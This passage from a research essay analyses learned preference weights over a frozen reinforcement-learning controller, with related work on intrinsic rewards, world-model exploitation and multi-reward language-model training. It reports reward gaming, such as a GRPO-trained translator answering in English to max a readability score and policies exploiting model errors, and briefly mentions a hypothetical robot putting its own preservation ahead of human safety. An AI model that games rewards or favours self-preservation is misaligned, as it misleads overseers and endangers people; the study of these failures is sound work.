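Ties and poor coverage are both consistent with missing calls, but the odd weights should appear in different states depending on which is responsible. Such a tie occurs only when the agent has one point of energy left, so it can explain at most one state per episode. If the cause is poor coverage, high energy weights should also appear when the agent has 2 or more points left, and the agent should keep moving in states where it would stop if its energy forecasts were accurate.

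As a rough estimate, if the forecasts on the last point of energy are accurate to within a quarter of a point, the agent would fail to ask for help only when energy had more than about 95 percent of the weight. To explain the missing calls, energy would need that much weight at the end of about 360 episodes in every 1,000. If the forecasts are less accurate, the agent could miss the call under many other preferences, and the controller would have the kind of weakness that Liu and colleagues describe.

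### Weights that make no difference

The energy weight may also have no effect in some states, because every preference leads to the same action. Survival then doesn't depend on which preference the agent has, and the function's output will depend on what it learned in similar states. Energy would be a natural default, since it had full priority in more than half of the states recorded in the basic world.

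Liu and colleagues prove that if all the inner policies take the same action in certain states, an agent that switches between them must take it there too. They give asking for help as an example. Where all preferences lead to a call for help, changing the weights cannot remove the call. If the agent's final states were all like that, the help rate would stay near 1.00. In the 36 percent of episodes without a call, the preference the function chose led to a different action. Harmless weights may therefore explain some of the odd states, but not the missing calls.

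A broader kind of arbitrariness is harder to rule out. With an empty box and 2 or more points of energy, all preferences that avoid a call for help are equally good for survival in the basic world. Suppose that full achievement priority makes the agent walk left, full energy priority makes it walk right because of a faulty forecast, and both moves keep it alive. The energy weight would then affect the agent's behaviour and rely on an error, but the function's preference for energy over achievement would still be arbitrary.

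Another possibility is that the inner controller largely ignores its weights. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent can do this and still score well on the field's standard measures. Those measures mostly assess the range of outcomes an agent can produce, and do not check whether each preference produced the outcome it should have. Expected utility, a popular measure, credits each preference with the best outcome in the whole set, even if the agent reached that outcome under a different preference.

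One proposal is to measure controllability, the degree to which a change in preference changes behaviour as intended. For linear weights, this can be measured by ranking the preferences by their weight on an objective, ranking them again by the return on that objective, and checking how closely the two orders match.

Liu and colleagues' inner controller would probably do well on such a test. In the basic world, average fruit collection rises from 0.43 to 1.99 per episode as priority shifts from energy to achievement, with an increase at every step, so the controller as a whole clearly responds to its weights. But these averages come from complete episodes with a constant preference. They could rise at every step even if the weights had no effect, or the wrong effect, in a few states near the end that constant preferences seldom reach.

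### How many states could be affected

Liu and colleagues do not count the odd preferences, but their other figures limit how many states in the basic world could have had no battery left. The 1,000 episodes they analysed contained 15,009 states, one for each step. The last battery can come no later than step 5b + 1, which averages 11 if the three box sizes are equally common. So at most about 11,000 states had a battery left, and at least about 4,000 had none. This holds even if the agent sometimes missed a battery, because it would then have died sooner. At most 5,000 states had no battery left, or five per episode.

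Achievement dominated in 2,576 of the states without a battery, which leaves roughly 1,400 to 2,400 with some other preference. An unusual mix of box sizes in the sample could change the lower figure by one or two hundred.

Not all of these states favoured energy. Liu and colleagues also list the number and average length of uninterrupted stretches for each kind of preference. Multiplying the two gives about 7,690 states with full energy priority, 2,760 with full achievement priority and 4,550 in between, of which about 1,200 leaned towards achievement. Even if none of these 1,200 had a battery left, energy would still have had roughly half the weight or more in about 200 states without a battery. An unusual mix of box sizes could account for so few states.

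The number of states that combined an empty box with full energy priority could thus be between zero and about 2,400. If near-ties on the last point of energy explain the missing calls for help, the number is probably at least a few hundred.

The same method gives little information about the advanced world, where Liu and colleagues noticed the problem. Agents there often died before emptying the box and collected only 1.14 batteries on average.

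### A return to energy that looks like hunger

An odd preference can easily pass for a sensible one. In Liu and colleagues' sample episode from the basic world, the agent collects a battery and turns to fruit, but its preference shifts back towards energy as its reserves run low, which looks like hunger returning after a meal.

The description doesn't specify whether a battery remained at that point. If one did, the shift makes sense because the agent needed to recharge. Otherwise, the agent had no way to satisfy its apparent hunger, and the episode is an example of the puzzle.

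The second reading is more likely if the episode was typical. When achievement dominated, the box was empty in 93.3 percent of states, and nothing in the rules refills it. The battery the agent collected just before going after fruit was therefore probably the last one, and the box would still have been empty when the preference shifted back. This is less certain if Liu and colleagues chose the episode because it showed several changes of priority.

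The number of stretches of energy priority fits this reading. The 1,000 episodes contained 2,598 of them, or about 2.6 per episode, while the box held two batteries on average. A final stretch after the last battery in many episodes could explain the difference, but so could brief fluctuations that split one stretch into two while the agent waits for a battery.

Even in the opening stretch, the agent may search less than the weights suggest. It can reach any cell of the three-by-three grid in at most four moves, but it prioritised energy for five steps before collecting a battery. That timing matches the schedule that brings the most energy reward, in which the agent lets its energy fall to 1 point before collecting one, so it was probably waiting for at least part of that time.

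The same question applies to the sample episode from the advanced world. After collecting a battery and returning to safety, the agent prioritises energy for several steps. Liu and colleagues say this happens "when maintaining energy becomes more important". But only a battery can restore energy in these worlds, and they again don't say whether the box still held one.

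## Does serving the outer objective keep the preferences meaningful?

Training on survival doesn't tend to keep each weight in line with its name, which makes the odd energy weights more troubling. Liu and colleagues prove several theorems about how long an agent can survive when it acts only through a frozen inner controller, and all of them would still hold if someone shuffled the names of the preferences. Earlier research on rewards for limited agents also found that an agent may serve its designer best by pursuing things that the designer's objective doesn't include.

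### What the theorems establish

The theorems describe a simplified agent with finitely many states, actions and preferences. In each state, the inner controller takes one specific action under each preference, so an action is available only if at least one preference leads to it. The preference function determines which available action the agent takes.

Let v_all(s) be the greatest discounted survival that any policy can achieve from state s, and v_mix(s) the greatest that a preference function can achieve through the inner controller. The theorem on restricted optimality is:

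v_mix(s) ≤ v_all(s) for every state s

The two are equal everywhere if the preferences make an optimal policy available. Restricting the agent to fewer actions can never lengthen its life, and doesn't shorten it as long as a best action remains available in every state.

The agent also never needs to mix preferences at random. The expected survival from a random mixture is a weighted average of the expected survival under each preference, so it can't exceed that of the best one. Using a function that returns one preference per state, as in the experiments, therefore doesn't lower the best expected survival the agent can achieve.

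The next theorem limits how much the restriction can cost:

largest gap ≤ γ / (1 − γ) × ‖P‖ × ε × V

The largest gap is the greatest difference between v_all(s) and v_mix(s) in any state. γ is the discount factor, and V is the greatest value of v_all(s). P is the table of probabilities that each action leads from one state to another. ‖P‖ is the largest row total in P, which is 1 because the probabilities in each row sum to 1.

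The remaining term, ε, is the representation error. The error in each state is the sum, over all actions, of the absolute differences between an optimal policy's action probabilities and those of the closest mixture of available actions. The term ε is the largest of these sums across all states.

The bound comes from adding up the losses from each departure from the optimal policy. An agent that departs once and then behaves optimally loses at most γ × ε × V. An agent that keeps departing can lose that much at every step, and the discounted losses add up to at most 1 / (1 − γ) times that amount.

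The skill inheritance theorem concerns states in which every preference leads to the same action, such as calling for help. Let π(s, w) be the action the controller takes in state s under preference w. If π(s, w) = a for every w, the agent takes action a in state s, whatever its preference function returns.

If only some preferences lead to action a, the preference function's output determines whether a occurs. Liu and colleagues argue that training will lead the function to such an action as long as the action doesn't reduce survival. They don't prove this, and the claim is too strong, because the actor follows increases in the critic's estimate and an action that merely does no harm produces no increase. Their warning that the upper level may use an unsafe behaviour is better supported, provided the repertoire contains one that helps survival in some state.

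### Swapping the names

These proofs do not depend on what the weights stand for. A preference matters only through the action it produces, so the proofs would hold unchanged if the energy preference were renamed "number 7".

Suppose a simple controller has two preferences, and a second controller is identical except that its preferences swap when the battery box is empty.

| Situation and priority | Original controller | Controller with swapped names |
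|---|---|---|
| Battery left, energy priority | Fetch the battery | Fetch the battery |
| Battery left, achievement priority | Pick fruit | Pick fruit |
| Box empty, energy priority | Ask for help | Pick fruit |
| Box empty, achievement priority | Pick fruit | Ask for help |

With the original controller, the agent lives longest by favouring energy while a battery remains and achievement afterwards. With the swapped names, it lives longest by favouring energy throughout, even when no battery is left. Yet the two agents take exactly the same actions and live equally long.

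The swap works for any number of preferences and can differ from state to state. For each state s, pick a one-to-one renaming σ of the preferences. Let the new controller act under preference w as the old one acted under σ(w). If the old preference function returned e(s), let the new one return σ⁻¹(e(s)), which is the preference that σ turns into e(s). The agent's action is then:

π(s, σ(σ⁻¹(e(s)))) = π(s, e(s))

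The agent takes the same action as before, so every episode unfolds as it did before, and v_mix, ε and the gap don't change. Survival training therefore gives the same score to preferences that keep their intended meaning and to preferences that have lost it.

The argument concerns what training rewards, and it doesn't predict that the preferences' names will stop matching the behaviour they produce. In the real agent, each preference stays tied to the behaviour it acquired in the first stage of training. Where the controller's forecasts are good, a high energy weight sends the agent to a battery, so the preference function will use that weight when the agent needs one. The preference function also tends to give similar weights in similar states, which helps keep its use of each weight consistent.

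A weight's meaning therefore depends only on the first stage. In a state that this stage covered poorly, a faulty forecast can have the same effect as the swap, because it makes the same name refer to a different action.

Liu and colleagues call the preference "directly interpretable because each component corresponds to one explicitly defined objective". The formula that scores the actions is interpretable in this way, but the resulting behaviour is not always. They acknowledge in their appendix on risks that the cause of a readable output may not itself be readable.

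### How informative the bound is

With the numbers from the experiments, the bound provides almost no information about the quality of a repertoire. The discount factor is 0.99, so γ / (1 − γ) is 99.

The representation error ε is either 0 or 2. The inner controller chooses a single action in each state under each preference, and there is always an optimal policy that also chooses a single action in each state. If the best action is available in a state, the error there is 0. If it isn't, the optimal policy gives that action a probability of 1, while every available mixture gives it 0 and spreads a probability of 1 over other actions, so the differences add up to 2. One such state makes ε equal to 2 for the whole world.

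The agent can live for at most 21 steps in the basic world. Under the theorem, it earns a reward for every state in which it is alive, so V is 1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99²⁰, or about 19.0. The bound is therefore either zero or 99 × 2 × 19.0, which is about 3,800 steps. The training reward leaves out the final step, which lowers the nonzero bound to about 3,600.

The measured gap between the direct survival controller and the learned preference function is about one step. The comparison is loose, because the bound concerns discounted survival from the worst state and the experiment measured average survival from random starting positions. But no gap could come near the bound of 3,800 steps, because no agent in this world lives longer than 21. The bound is so high because it allows for the worst possible mistake at every step of an infinite lifetime. For controllers that choose single actions, a nonzero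 bound is smaller than V only if γ is below one third, and an agent with that discount factor would hardly give weight to anything beyond the next few steps.

Liu and colleagues predict that a richer repertoire will reduce the representation error and therefore the gap. They suggest varying the repertoire to test whether the gap follows the bound. In the basic world, the gap couldn't follow the bound, because the bound would stay at about 3,800 steps until every state had a best action available and then drop to zero, while the real gap could shrink gradually. They could safely make the weaker prediction that making more actions available can never shorten the longest life the agent could achieve.

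Errors can also enlarge a repertoire. Suppose that in some state with an empty box, every preference leads to a call for help. If a forecasting error makes one preference keep the agent moving instead, the error adds an available action. Under the theorems, this action counts as much as one the controller learned properly, so the gap may shrink because of the error.

It is also unclear how much of the one-step gap comes from the repertoire. Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to representation error, but their theorem compares the best possible policies, and a trained preference function may fall short of the best one available to it. The measured gap has two parts:

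(longest possible life − longest life available through the controller) + (longest available life − life under the trained function)

Only the first part is due to the repertoire. The second could come from inaccurate estimates by the critic, too little training, or the difficulty of following a gradient when the agent's actions change in jumps. The direct controller appears to have reached the maximum in the basic world, so its training probably adds nothing to the gap there, but this is uncertain in the advanced world.

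Researchers could separate the two parts in the basic world, which is small enough to check state by state. They would record the controller's actions in each state under a fine grid of preferences, then calculate the longest average life those actions allow. A result near 16 steps would point to imperfect training, and a result near 15 would point to the repertoire. Neither result would show whether the weights keep their meaning.

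### Internal rewards for limited agents

There can be good reasons to give an agent goals that differ from its designer's. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) treat the choice of goals as an optimization problem in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*. They take their cue from evolution, which favours reproduction but has produced animals that also enjoy eating, playing and exploring. Their agent learns throughout its life from an internal reward r, while a separate fitness function F scores the life as a whole. The optimal reward r* is the one that leads to the highest expected fitness:

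r* = arg max E[F(h)], over all rewards r in R

Here R is the set of rewards under consideration, and h is the history that results when the agent learns from r in a randomly chosen environment. The set includes a reward given to the agent directly for fitness, so the optimal reward cannot produce less fitness than that one.

In their hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is in one corner and water in another, and their positions vary from life to life. Fitness rises by 1 for every step on which the agent isn't hungry, and each meal prevents hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness directly, but the agent can't eat while thirsty, and after drinking it has a 10 percent chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

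Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 internal rewards, each of which gave a value to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This was the best one:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the upper row matters most. In that row, thirst lowers the agent's reward by 0.04, the penalty that gave the best results. Every reward function that beat the best purely fitness-based one penalised thirst there. Some other reward functions made the agent drink so much that it didn't eat often enough.

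The lower row seems to make thirst desirable for an agent that has just eaten. Singh and colleagues leave this row out when they calculate the thirst penalty, because the agent is so rarely in those states. For the same reason, the row's two values probably had little effect on fitness, so the search could leave them misleading.

The boxes experiment uses the same grid, with boxes in two of the corners. A closed box contains food, but the agent must open it and eat on the next step, before the food escapes. An open box has a 10 percent chance of closing again at each step. The search covered 54,000 rewards based on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes.

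*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer account of this work by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, lists the best rewards. Opening a box adds nothing to fitness unless the agent eats. Yet when food was available throughout a life of 10,000 steps, the best reward gave a hungry agent 0.1 or 0.2 when it had just opened a box, and between −0.05 and −0.01 in other hungry states.

In a harsher version, the agent lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes contained no food for the first 10,000. The best reward again favoured opening boxes, so the agent had already learned to reach and open them by the time food appeared. The agent also learned to run back and forth between the two boxes, which usually yields more food than waiting at one. In both versions, the best reward outperformed the best fitness-based reward on average over 200 sampled environments.

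In the first 10,000 steps, the agent repeatedly opened empty boxes, which looks as pointless as favouring energy when there is none to collect. Opening the boxes helped later because the agent was still learning. The battery agent's controller is frozen, so its odd weights can help only through the actions they produce in the current episode.

### Compensating for particular weaknesses

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) varied the agent's limits directly in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*. In one experiment, a simulated bird looks for worms in a three-by-three grid with three dead-end corridors. It can see where the worm is, but it plans only d steps ahead, with d between 0 and 9. If the worm is beyond that range, a bird rewarded only for eating rates all actions equally and moves at random.

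They added a reward for doing things the bird hadn't done recently. If the bird last took an action in the same state c steps ago, taking it again earned an amount proportional to 1 − 1/c. They searched for the best combination of the two rewards at each planning depth, then measured how often the bird ate over 200,000 steps, averaged over 200 trials.

With d = 0, the bird can't plan, so no reward helps. For values of d between 0 and 8, the additional reward helped greatly by making up for the bird's limited planning, and in some cases it was worth at least two extra steps of planning. From d = 8 upwards, the bird's plans can reach a worm from anywhere, so the reward for eating is already the best and a separate internal goal no longer has an advantage.

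Planning ahead doesn't solve the problem if the bird can see a worm only when the bird is in the same cell. In Singh and colleagues' version of this experiment, a bird rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms in 10,000 steps, while one that moved at random caught 60.5. The first bird got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had found some before. The best internal reward weighted eating at 0.147 and actions the bird hadn't tried recently at 0.989, and it raised the average to 408.7 worms. In a longer test by Sorg and colleagues, a bird with this reward ate about 65 percent as many worms as one that could remember which corridors it had checked.

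Another of their experiments is closer to the battery puzzle, because the agent's model is wrong in particular places. The bird can't distinguish between two cells in a dark room. When rewarded only for eating, it repeatedly enters and leaves the room on the same side, because its model predicts that it will sometimes come out on the other side. It eats 0.0138 worms per step. The best internal reward heavily penalises states in which the model has made poor predictions. With this reward, the bird takes the long way round and eats 0.0895 worms per step, almost as many as the best agent that always avoids the room (0.0903).

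The same reward also worked in a world where a powerful fan replaced the dark room. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step there, compared with 0.0806 for a reward tuned to that world and 0.0335 for the plain reward for eating.

In these worlds, the best reward steered the bird away from the errors in its model. If Liu and colleagues' explanation of the battery puzzle is right, survival training instead used the errors, producing high energy weights in certain states because the forecasts there were wrong. Either strategy can serve the designer's objective, which does not distinguish between them.

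A designer who wants to help the agent without changing its goal can use shaping rewards, which give it extra feedback but don't change which policies are optimal. Singh and colleagues point out that the influence of these rewards fades as the agent learns, so they can't produce the constant exploration that the worm-hunting bird needs. The internal goal has to differ permanently from the designer's to make up for a lasting weakness in the agent.

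*Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (Niekum, 2010) replaced the exhaustive search with genetic programming, which evolves small programs by selection. In the hungry-thirsty world, programs that used only hunger and thirst produced a better reward than the best of the 3,240, since they weren't limited to preset values. Adding the agent's position as an input improved the result slightly, and adding two or four irrelevant random inputs slowed the search only a little.

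These are early results from one small world, but they suggest that a search with more freedom can find better internal goals. The battery agent's preference function, a neural network, also has a lot of freedom. But a person can check a table of four values far more easily than an evolved program or a network.

Liu and colleagues' design can be seen as a version of the optimal reward problem, in which the frozen controller is the limited agent, survival is the designer's objective, and the weights set the internal goal at each step. In the original problem, the optimal reward can't do worse than the designer's own objective because that objective is among the candidates. The battery agent lacks this guarantee because its weights cover only achievement, energy and, in the advanced world, safety, and no combination of these is the same as survival. It can therefore do worse than an agent trained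 directly on survival, as it did in the experiments.

### Was the battery agent exploiting anything?

One could argue that the battery agent exploited nothing. Its designers asked for survival, and it survived longer within the rules of its world. Nobody would call it an exploit if a penalty for thirst helped an agent eat more. When Liu and colleagues analyze their results, they present the odd energy weights as a way of making good use of an existing policy. But when they discuss risks, they use the same weights as their main example of a function exploiting correlations that its designer didn't intend.

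The objection is right about the outer objective, since training rewarded survival time and the agent did survive longer. But Liu and colleagues also recommend the weights as an aid to debugging and auditing. For that purpose, the weights fail if a high weight on energy keeps the agent moving only because a forecast is wrong, however long the agent lives. The agent is then exploiting an error in its controller, even though it serves the outer objective. If the weight makes no difference to survival, there is no exploit, because the agent gains nothing.

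Much of the disagreement comes from treating three questions as one. A preference may or may not compensate for a weak lower level, its weights may or may not keep their intended meaning, and the outer objective may or may not include everything people want. The answers can differ within a single case:

| Case | Compensates for a weak lower level? | Keeps its intended meaning? | Does the outer objective include what people want? |
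|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for thirst | Yes | Yes | Yes, if only eating matters |
| High energy weight with an empty box, useful because of a faulty forecast | Yes | No | Yes, if only survival matters |
| High energy weight with an empty box, where all preferences give the same action | No | No | Yes, if only survival matters |
| Direct survival controller | No | It has no weights | No, if people also want fruit |

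Compensation is useful in itself. Once nothing remains to collect, neither achievement nor energy leads the controller to keep the agent going, so a preference that happens to do so helps. But the benefit depends on the controller. The worm-hunting bird no longer needed its additional reward once it could plan eight steps ahead. Better forecasts might likewise make the odd energy weights useless, or even harmful if those weights then led to early calls for help.

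Rewards can also compensate without losing their meaning. The agent with a penalty for thirst went to drink, and the bird with a reward for untried actions explored. Anyone who read those rewards could have predicted roughly what the agents would do. A high energy weight with an empty box allows no such prediction. This matters to anyone who relies on the weights, such as an operator who sees a robot giving full priority to energy and assumes it is heading to the charger.

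An incomplete outer objective is a separate problem that can arise without preference weights. The direct survival controller has none, yet in the basic world it neglects both fruit and a safe ending. More accurate forecasts and more readable weights wouldn't fix this, because the survival reward includes neither fruit nor a safe ending. Liu and colleagues mention a more serious possibility, a household robot that puts its own preservation ahead of human safety. This could happen even if the robot's controller were flawless and its weights meant exactly what their names suggest.

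## Do other systems with a learned upper level behave this way?

Other optimised upper levels have exploited flaws in learned parts of their systems, often in situations that training covered poorly. In most of the measured cases, the upper level was maximising a predicted score, so exploiting the flaw raised the prediction but made the real result worse. In the battery experiments, by contrast, the simulator itself counted the agent's survival, so anything the preference function gained from a faulty forecast was real.

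### Subgoals out of reach

In a hierarchical agent, an upper level sets a subgoal and the level below tries to reach it. In *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight*, Levy, Platt and colleagues (2017) trained agents with up to three levels, including a simulated ant that walks from room to room. A subgoal is a state, such as a set of joint positions and velocities, and the level below gets at most H attempts to reach it.

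All levels learn at the same time, so a subgoal that fails early in training may work later, when the level below has improved. The algorithm rewrites its training records to keep this from disrupting the upper level's learning. If the upper level set state A as the subgoal and the agent ended up in state B, the record lists B as the subgoal. The upper level then learns as though the level below always succeeds.

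Because of the rewriting, every subgoal in the records is one that the agent reached within H attempts, so the upper level's critic has no training data on more distant ones. It still assigns them values, and if those values happen to be high, the upper level starts to propose distant subgoals. The agent may then behave erratically, because the level below hasn't been trained on them.

Levy and colleagues added a subgoal test to prevent this. The algorithm tests 30 percent of proposals. During a test, the level below must follow its current policy without the random variation it otherwise uses to explore. If it misses the subgoal, the upper level receives a reward of −H, with nothing added for later steps. An ordinary proposal loses at most 1 point, while H is at least 10 in the robot tasks.

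If no policy could reach a subgoal in H attempts, these penalties are the only evidence about it, so its value falls to −H. If the level below can already reach the subgoal, the test changes almost nothing. If it could learn to reach the subgoal but hasn't yet, the value falls only a little, because the rewritten records greatly outnumber the tests.

Without the test, the upper levels of three-level agents always learned to set unrealistic subgoals, and the critic gave these subgoals high values. A version that penalised every missed subgoal, even when the level below had been exploring, also did worse than the full method, probably because it taught the upper levels to be too cautious.

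As in Liu and colleagues' explanation of the battery puzzle, the upper level ends up favouring inputs on which a network had too little training. But here that network is the upper level's own critic, and relying on it harms the agent. The remedy, a test that penalises missed subgoals, is also hard to apply to the battery agent. Its inner controller returns an action under any weights, and nothing in the agent's training defines failure for an energy weight.

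### A planner above a frozen lower level

The system in *Mind the Gap* (Caselli, Massafra and colleagues, 2026) is closer in structure to the battery agent. It adds an upper level for longer tasks to a frozen, pretrained planner for short ones. The upper level searches over macro-actions, which are compressed descriptions of longer stretches of behaviour. It uses a learned model to predict where each sequence of macro-actions would lead, picks the sequence whose predicted end is closest to the goal, and gives the first predicted state to the frozen planner as a subgoal.

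The main test of the system was PushT, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. The table gives success rates for goals 50 and 75 steps from the start, averaged over three random seeds, with the best settings found for each method.

| Method | 50 steps | 75 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen planner alone | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| With unrestricted upper level | 38.7% | 15.3% |
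| With upper level restricted to familiar macro-actions | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Same restriction, all subgoals set at the start | 64.0% | 22.0% |

The unrestricted upper level made the agent worse at the longer tasks it was supposed to help with. The frozen planner wasn't the main problem, since it succeeded in 73.3 percent of the 50-step tasks when Caselli and colleagues gave it subgoals from recorded successful behaviour.

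They then compared the upper level's predictions for recorded macro-actions with its predictions for those its search had chosen. For the recorded macro-actions, the prediction error was 0.081 at the intermediate subgoal and 0.216 at the end. For the chosen ones, it was 0.347 and 0.011. The search had found plans that appeared to finish almost exactly at the goal but passed through a poor intermediate state, which was the only part the frozen planner received.

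During training, the model had seen only macro-actions from real behaviour, whereas the search could pick any combination of numbers. Restricting the search to the neighbourhood of real examples improved the results at both distances, but it didn't make the upper level reliable. At 50 steps, the restricted version beat the frozen planner only when it set all its subgoals at the start, but at 75 steps, setting them all at the start reduced its success rate by about a third. A larger model has done much better on PushT, so the weakness may be specific to small models.

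This is good evidence that optimising an upper level over a frozen lower one can produce instructions that score well but mean little. The parallel is incomplete, though, because the error was in the upper level's predictions. Such plans would have scored badly if the planner had learned from whether the block actually reached its target, as the preference function learned from actual survival.

The two levels can also be mismatched without any exploitation. *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* (2026) points out that a well-trained planner and a well-trained controller can still fail together, because the planner produces plans the controller can't carry out. Its method retrains both levels on the attempts that succeeded.

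In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning*, Bista (2026) warns that a high-level policy can hide bugs in a low-level one by compensating for them in strange ways. This is more like the battery agent's problem. An unreachable subgoal soon lowers the success rate, but successful compensation raises the score, so an engineer who looks only at the score has no reason to search for the bug. The battery agent's odd weights were discovered only because Liu and colleagues recorded them.

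### Controllers trained inside a learned model

A world model is a network that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent's actions. A policy can train on these predictions instead of real experience, which may be slow or expensive to collect. The policy is then optimised against an imperfect world model, which supplies the policy's experience rather than carrying out its instructions.

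David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber ran into this problem in 2018 when they trained a controller entirely inside a world model. According to Kieto (2026), in *Learning in Dreams, Winning in Reality*, the controller exploited the model's errors, and Ha and Schmidhuber responded by making the model noisier.

Kieto's experiments from October 2026 show that the problem persists. They use a computer game with 206 units, in which two teams of five heroes fight over lanes and towers. The policy controls one team and learns only from imagined episodes of 1,400 steps. Real games provide data for the world model and are used to test the policy.

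In two early runs, the policy repeatedly improved until it won about 30 of 60 real games, then dropped to between zero and eight wins within four to six updates. No measurement inside the world model predicted these drops. In the run that Kieto analysed, no internal measure, including imagined reward and imagined deaths, had a correlation with real wins stronger than 0.37 in either direction. The number of kills in real games had a correlation of 0.84 with wins, and the number of deaths had a correlation of 0.82.

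Both fell along with the wins because the policy was learning to stop fighting. The world model predicted too much reward for gaining experience safely, and the training reward penalised deaths, so avoiding fights scored well in the model's imagined rollouts.

The model was also less accurate in the situations the policy created. On its original training data, it predicted about the right number of falling towers. On games played by the final policy, it predicted 1.79 times as many as actually fell, and retraining on the policy's recent games reduced this to 1.16. To measure the effect of retraining, Kieto froze both versions of the model and trained the same starting policy in each. The policy trained in the old model won 49.0 percent of real games, and the policy trained in the new one won 58.2 percent.

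Two further changes, removing the penalty for deaths and keeping the policy close to the best version found in real games, stopped the collapses. The final policy won 70.2 percent of its games from one side of the map. It won none from the other side, but the game's built-in opponent also won none from that side when it played against itself.

The final policy's style of play matched the world model's errors. Heroes in the world model died less than half as often as they should have, and in real games the policy lost 3.3 heroes for every kill. The model also produced few stuns, which briefly disable an opponent, and the policy used a stun before 7 percent of its kills, compared with 26 percent for the built-in opponent. Kieto describes the link as an inference that needs an experiment, and notes that the policy played much the same way before the model was retrained.

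If the coverage explanation of the battery puzzle is right, both cases arise because a network is accurate on familiar data but wrong in the situations a newly trained policy reaches. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of fixed simulators, which fail most often on states that a changed policy visits. Kieto's policy lost real games by exploiting its model, so testing it in the real game exposed the fault, but a survival test would not expose the battery agent's odd weights.

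### Robots and the limits of reassuring tests

Similar failures have occurred in robotics research, though their cause is less clear. *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) reproduced a method that alternates between improving a world model and a policy, using both real and imagined experience. Over two rounds, the policy's success rate on a simulated task fell from 59 percent to 46 percent and then to 14 percent. The method trains the policy to copy selected examples, so the policy may have learned from bad examples without learning to exploit the world model's errors.

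A world model can also be too optimistic from the start. *World Models Dream of Success* (2026) examined a released robot model whose values for failed and successful runs differed by only 0.002. A policy trained inside such a model would get little training signal to avoid failure. Further training that included 140 ordinary failures widened the gap to 0.014. Using 140 failures made by changing the actions partway through recorded runs instead widened it to 0.124. These failures shared their beginnings with the recorded runs, but that may not be the only reason for the larger improvement, because the two sets also differed in the type and timing of the failures.

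*Dream-MPC* (2026) looked for exploitation and found little sign of it. It compared predicted with actual returns on a task in which an agent swings up a two-part pendulum, and the differences were small across three training seeds with ten test episodes each. This is probably because the method predicts only a short way ahead and replans at every step, so errors have little time to accumulate.

*Rollback* (2026) replayed the actions from eight failed robot episodes five times each in a world model, and its reward model reported no false successes in the 40 replays. In *PlayWorld* (2026), a world model's predicted success rates for a range of robot policies had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates.

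These last two results show that a world model can help judge existing behaviour. They are weaker evidence about a policy trained to maximise the model's predictions, because such a policy may lead to situations where those predictions are too favourable. Kieto's model also looked accurate until the policy trained inside it reached new situations.

### Learned rewards in games and teams

The systems closest in purpose to a preference function learn how much different rewards should count. In 2019, DeepMind reported on agents that had learned to play capture the flag in a version of the video game Quake III Arena. Each agent had its own internal rewards for events such as picking up a flag or tagging an opponent, and learned to play by maximising them. An evolutionary process replaced less successful agents in the population with copies of more successful ones and made small random changes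 to the copies' rewards. The outer objective was to win matches, so this is a large-scale version of the optimal reward problem.

An internal reward could therefore survive if it helped its agent win, whether or not its size made sense to a person, much like the battery agent's learned preferences. But the internal rewards changed during training and didn't vary from one state to the next. The policy also kept learning under them, so an agent that responded badly to a reward could improve with practice, whereas the battery agent's frozen controller can't correct its response to an unusual preference.

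The weights in Xia and Herrmann's teams do change at every step, but learning them had only a small effect. Across four tasks, the full method achieved 0.4 to 1.6 percent higher hypervolume, a measure of how good a range of trade-offs a method can achieve, than a version without learned individual preferences. With only three random seeds per task, some of these differences are smaller than the variation between runs. Xia and Herrmann report no exploitation, but it would be hard to observe when the weights barely change the results.

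### Reward weights for language models

Developers often reward a language model for several things at once, such as accuracy, brevity and correct formatting. One of these rewards can come to dominate training even if all of them have equal, fixed weights. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) showed this for GRPO, a common training algorithm. The model writes several answers to a prompt, GRPO adds up the rewards for each answer, and training reinforces the answers whose total is above the group's average. A reward that varies widely between answers has more effect on which totals are above average than one that varies little.

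With uncorrelated rewards and a large number of answers, the correlation between reward i and the training signal is:

σᵢ / σ

Here σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i, and σ is the standard deviation of the total. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the standard deviation of the total is √26, or about 5.1. The first reward's correlation with the training signal is then 0.20, and the second's is 0.98.

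In the experiments on translation from English into Japanese, one reward measured accuracy and the other measured readability, and the readability reward varied more. The table gives the results for a small Llama model. For the last column, another language model compared each version's translations with the untrained model's, so 50 percent means no improvement.

| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to untrained model |
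|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| GRPO with each reward rescaled | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

In one example, the model trained with GRPO answered in English and scored 0.99 for readability, because the measure penalised difficult Japanese words and an English sentence contains none. With a different base model, GRPO again raised readability and lowered accuracy, but the judge preferred its translations to the untrained model's in 66 percent of comparisons, so a dominant reward is not always harmful overall.

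This is the clearest measured case of an objective dominating because of its variance. However, no learned weight grew. The nominal weights stayed equal, so anyone who read them would have concluded that accuracy and readability mattered equally. Ichihara and colleagues corrected the imbalance by dividing each reward's deviation from the group average by that reward's standard deviation, which gives uncorrelated rewards equal influence. This removes an accidental priority but doesn't show that the objectives should have equal priority.

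In He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, the weights themselves follow the variation. For each batch of answers, the method divides a reward's standard deviation by its mean, giving the coefficient of variation, or CV. Each objective's weight is its share of the total:

weight of objective k = CVₖ / (sum of all CVs)

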